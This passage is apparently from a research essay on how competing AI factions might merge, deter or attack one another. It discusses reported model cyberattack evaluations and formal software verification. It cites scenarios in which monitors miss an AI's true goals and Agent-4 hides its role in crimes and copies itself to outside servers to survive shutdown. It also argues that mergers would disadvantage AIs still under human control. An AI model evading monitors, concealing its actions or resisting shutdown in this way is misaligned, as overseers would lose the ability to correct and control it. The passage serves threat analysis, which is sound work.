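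Merger would probably be easier between two factions than among many. Two need only one agreement, which includes everyone except people. If each faction independently had an 80 per cent chance of accepting a given design, two would both accept it 64 per cent of the time, but five would all accept it only 33 per cent of the time. More factions would also mean more inspections, but merging would keep the number low. Five factions that built a single successor would need five inspections, one by each faction. If they relied on promises to one another instead, they would need 20, because each would have to examine the other four.

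When there are more than two factions, they also do not all have to merge at once. If factions could make binding promises, the deadlock in the elimination model would end, because any two of three equal factions could merge and dictate terms to the third. Each faction would hurry to find a partner before the other two merged. The first merger might be quicker to arrange among three factions than between two, but it would be more likely to lead to conquest.

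Dai also suggests why mergers might stop at two factions. Some minds may be unable to merge directly but able to rewrite their own goals. They could agree to adopt the same goals if a trusted third party checked that everyone had done so. Once only two groups were left, there would be no third party to check. On this account, several factions would tend to become two, and the standoff between those two would be unusually durable. But if AIs can verify a joint successor without help, a merger of all factions seems most likely when there are only two.

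People could act as the third party for some checks, such as confirming that a data centre was switched off, and human inspectors do such work in the later scenario. Confirming an AI's goals is much harder. In *AI 2027*, international monitors watch the United States install Consensus-1 but do not realise what its goals are.

Some people hope instead that AIs would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same laws would protect people's property. The economist Robin Hanson compared this to choosing a country to retire in, where it matters most that the inhabitants obey the law. Dai objects in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge would have no use for such laws. Dai adds that an AI people can shut down or alter would be a poor merger partner for one they cannot. Competition to merge could therefore put any AI still under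 human control at a disadvantage. People would have more reason to hope for such laws among several factions that could not merge than between two that could.

### Cyberattack and machine-checked defence

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described attacks on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, and that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

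In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, if an attack takes hours and the follower lags by months, the leader wins unless the follower's defence is already in place. Such an attack would also leave the winner almost as strong as before, which removes Copeland's main reason for thinking that several powers are safer than two.

But the test was easier than an attack on an AI faction would be. No security team was watching the network, whereas AI factions would presumably monitor theirs all the time. A setup error also gave the models a head start. The 12 successes were all against a single network, so they are weak evidence of how often the model would succeed against others. OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks were off, but this matters less here, since a hostile faction would have no such safeguards.

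Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges in an evaluation that includes attacks on real software and hardware, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category, so a well-prepared faction might still be safe from attackers at this level.

These results also matter for Millidge's argument about coalitions, which works best if the strengths of the weaker members add up. Members can combine their computing power, but their skill may not add up in the same way. On Irregular's hard challenges, the older model would need about three independent tries to match the newer model's chance of success in one. On AISI's network, repeated tries by the older model achieved nothing. A coalition of followers could have more computers than the leader and still be unable to break into its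 network, while the leader could break into all of theirs. To the extent that contests work like this, additional rivals offer less protection.

Defence is improving as well. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, work that used to take experts years. Programmers often test such libraries by feeding them huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether they crash, whereas a proof covers every possible input within its limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that these proofs are limited to 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of one kind of computer.

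This is a step toward the situation Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe, in which a defender searches so thoroughly that no flaws remain for an attacker to use. But a network with sound software can still be breached through a stolen password or a misconfigured setting, or destroyed by a bomb. The two results are compatible, because AISI tested attacks on a whole network, while Anthropic proved certain properties of some parts such a network might contain. Together they suggest that attackers have the advantage now but might lose some of it later.

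The transition to formally verified software could be dangerous. The first faction to finish checking its software would be safer than its rivals, but would know that this advantage was temporary. The search for proofs also reveals flaws that an attacker could use. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared repairs for hundreds of errors that earlier testing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read data. A faction could secretly repair its own copy of such a library and attack every rival that still used the old version.

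A computer can check a proof no matter who wrote it, so factions that distrusted each other could exchange repaired software with proofs attached, and each could confirm for itself that the repairs worked as stated. An alliance could then strengthen all its members' defences without much trust, which is harder to do with troops or missiles.

Cyberattacks are also easier to disguise than invasions. When there are only two factions, the victim of a sophisticated attack has one obvious suspect, but when there are five, it has four. If it cannot tell which of them attacked and retaliates against one at random, the attacker has only a one in four chance of being punished. A faction might also start a war between two others by imitating one of them. The threat of retaliation therefore deters attacks better between two factions than among several, unless the victim can reliably identify its attacker.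 In the later AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 takes care to hide its part in the crimes it assists.

An AI faction may be harder to destroy than a state, however, because it can keep spare copies of itself. Agent-4 survives shutdown in both the United States and China by copying itself to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers. Copies with little computing power can't do much, and Agent-4 recovers only because other governments agree to run it. A defeated faction would be more likely to find a host if several other factions remained, since some would want to revive an enemy of the victor.
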